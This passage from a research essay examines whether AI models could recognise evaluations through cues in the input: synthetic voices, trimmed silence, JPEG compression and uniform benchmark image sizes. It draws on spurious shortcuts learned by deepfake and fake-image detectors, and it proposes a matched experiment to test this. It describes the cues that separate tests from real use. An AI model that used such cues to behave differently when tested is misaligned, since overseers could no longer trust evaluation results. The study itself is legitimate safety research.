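| LSTM | 8.3% | 19.1% | 27.3% |

In a separate run, trimming the silence from only the test recordings raised the LSTM's error rate from 7.4% to 35.3%. Giving the detectors the length of the silence as an extra input didn't help, presumably because they could already measure it.

The detectors clearly relied on the silent parts, but perhaps not only on their length. Müller and colleagues point out that recorded silence contains faint room and microphone noise, which a synthesizer may imitate badly. Trimming the silence removes that legitimate clue too. The single-number network's results show that length was informative, but not how much the larger detectors used it.

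A later ASVspoof dataset had a similar flaw. Its human training recordings ranged fairly evenly from 10 to 20 seconds, while the synthetic ones clustered around 11.

Silence could separate voice tests from real use in the same way. A synthetic question may start at once and end cleanly, while a person's recording often includes a pause, a breath or the hum of a room. Whisper's preprocessing would keep much of this difference, because it turns digital silence into a single value, but room noise usually varies.

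### Fake-image detectors that relied on compression and size

GenImage, a dataset for training detectors of AI-generated images, takes its real photographs from ImageNet. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) point out that the photographs are JPEGs, mostly saved at quality 96, while the generated pictures are uncompressed. When they compressed the generated pictures, even at quality 95, detectors mistook many more of them for photographs.

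That result might also arise because compression destroys the marks that image generators leave. Grommelt and colleagues therefore tested one detector on uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such marks. It recognized 80.5% of them as real, rising to 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. The detector had learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph.

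The original size of a picture also affected detection, even though the software had scaled every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Most of the photographs were around 450 pixels per side, so they shrank more than the 256-pixel generated pictures, and different amounts of shrinking leave different traces. Detectors tended to do worse on photographs that were originally about the same size as the generated pictures in their training data.

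Grommelt and colleagues then trained detectors on photographs and generated pictures with the same compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across eight image generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000.

Some later researchers matched their test images more carefully. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), for example, compresses GenImage's generated pictures to about the same quality as its photographs. But Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, tested six recent detectors and found that common processing steps still strongly affected several of them.

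Ricker and colleagues also trained three detectors on CLIP vectors of the same 800 photographs and 800 generated pictures, varying only how the training images were compressed. CLIP is an image-and-caption encoder. Each detector scores an image from 0 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly generated), and the table shows how much compressing a test image changed that score on average.

| Compressed in training | Change for photographs | Change for generated pictures |
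|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, at random qualities | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only photographs | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only generated pictures | +0.62 | +0.25 |

Many models that answer questions about images use an encoder similar to CLIP. Stojnić and colleagues found that such encoders keep traces of how an image was processed. The detectors show that a later part of a model will use a compression trace if the trace predicts the right answer.

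### How test images differ from uploads

No published work seems to compare benchmark images with the images people send to assistants. Benchmark files can be very uniform, though. In all six fake-image datasets that Grommelt and colleagues list, the generated pictures are PNG files, and all the listed sizes are square. Uploads to assistants are probably more varied, with full-size phone photographs, screenshots, and pictures that a messaging app has already compressed.

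Image size alone could be a strong cue. Claude receives an image as squares of 28 by 28 pixels. An ImageNet photograph of 450 by 450 pixels takes up 289 squares (17 × 17) if nothing enlarges it first, while a large phone photograph takes up 4,784 on recent models. A developer could scale both to the same size, but traces of the original sizes would probably remain, as they did in GenImage.

### What experiments have tested so far

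Research on evaluation awareness has mostly used text. Li and colleagues asked models about written transcripts, and Heidari and colleagues trained probes on written prompts. No one appears to have run an equivalent experiment with recordings or photographs. Synthetic speech and file processing are available as evaluation cues, but no study has shown that models use them.

*Hearing is Believing?* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, in audio models. It includes a small check that comes close to the right experiment. To find out whether synthetic speech affected the results, the researchers had three people record 100 of the mathematics questions that had been in synthetic speech.

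On Qwen2-Audio, one measure of sycophancy was 70.2 for the synthetic voice and between 66.5 and 73.1 for the three human voices. A second measure was 23.5 for the synthetic voice and between 25.5 and 36.2 for the human voices. A small OpenAI model also gave similar results for synthetic and human speech. But 100 questions are too few to rule out a difference of several points, and mathematics questions are unlikely to make a model behave differently in a test.

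### A matched experiment

A better experiment would use requests where a model's behaviour in tests matters, such as harmful questions and opportunities to cheat, and harmless requests for comparison. People would speak in their own words, because reading aloud sounds different from talking. The researchers would transcribe each recording, including the hesitations, and synthesize the transcript in a copy of the speaker's voice, with the speaker's consent.

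Both recordings would then go through the same steps:

1. Trim the silence at the beginning and end to a fixed length.
2. Convert the recording to a single channel at 16,000 samples per second, and filter out everything above 7,000 hertz.
3. Compress and decompress it with one codec, the software that phone and internet calls use to make speech files smaller.
4. Adjust it to a fixed overall loudness.

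Adjusting loudness comes last because the other steps can change it. Without this adjustment, an encoder such as Whisper's could tell the recordings apart by volume alone.

The researchers would send both the human and synthetic recordings to the model several times and compare how often it refused, cheated or mentioned a test. If the model refuses about half the requests and each voice reads different ones, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 requests per voice to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in refusal rates. Having both voices read the same requests should reduce this number.

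A difference in behaviour would not prove that the model had recognized a test. It might have misheard a word in one of the recordings, which the researchers could check by comparing transcripts. It might also have reacted to a flatter tone of voice. To test this, they could run the human recording through a vocoder, the part of many synthesizers that generates the final waveform. This keeps the person's timing and intonation but adds traces of synthesis. If the model's behaviour changed for this version too, tone would be an unlikely explanation.

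Experimenters could also tell the model in some trials that the conversation is a test. If the model treats synthetic speech as a sign of a test, the synthetic voice should change the model's behaviour in the same direction as the announcement does, and should have less effect in trials where the model has been told.

If behaviour didn't differ, the researchers would need to know whether the cue had reached the model. A linear probe on the encoder's vectors could show whether human and synthetic recordings could still be told apart after processing. Repeating the experiment with unprocessed recordings would show whether the processing had removed a cue that the model normally uses.

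### Differences the processing would leave

The four steps equalize overall loudness, bandwidth and the silence at either end, but they don't remove differences in speech rhythm, pauses between words, volume changes within a sentence, breaths or room noise. Adding the same background noise to both recordings would partly hide these differences, but loud noise would also make the words harder to recognize.

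Synthesizers also leave traces. According to Singh and colleagues, Maya1 builds speech from a limited set of sound codes, which causes small rounding errors. MeloTTS tends to leave faint repeating patterns at high frequencies, along with unusual phase patterns. The filter would remove any of the repeating patterns above 7,000 hertz. A mel spectrogram discards phase, so most of the phase patterns would not reach a model like Whisper, but they could reach one that works on the waveform.

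The shared codec could preserve a difference between the human and synthetic recordings. If a phone had already compressed the human recording, it would end up compressed twice and the synthetic one only once. Grommelt and colleagues describe the same problem with JPEGs, where a second round of compression changes an image again. The researchers should therefore record people without compression.

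An experiment with images would be simpler, because both versions can come from the same photograph and differ only in processing. Researchers could collect photographs in the form people upload them, make a copy of each at a typical benchmark size and quality, and ask a model the same questions about both. Shrinking a photograph removes detail, so the questions should not depend on small print or distant objects.
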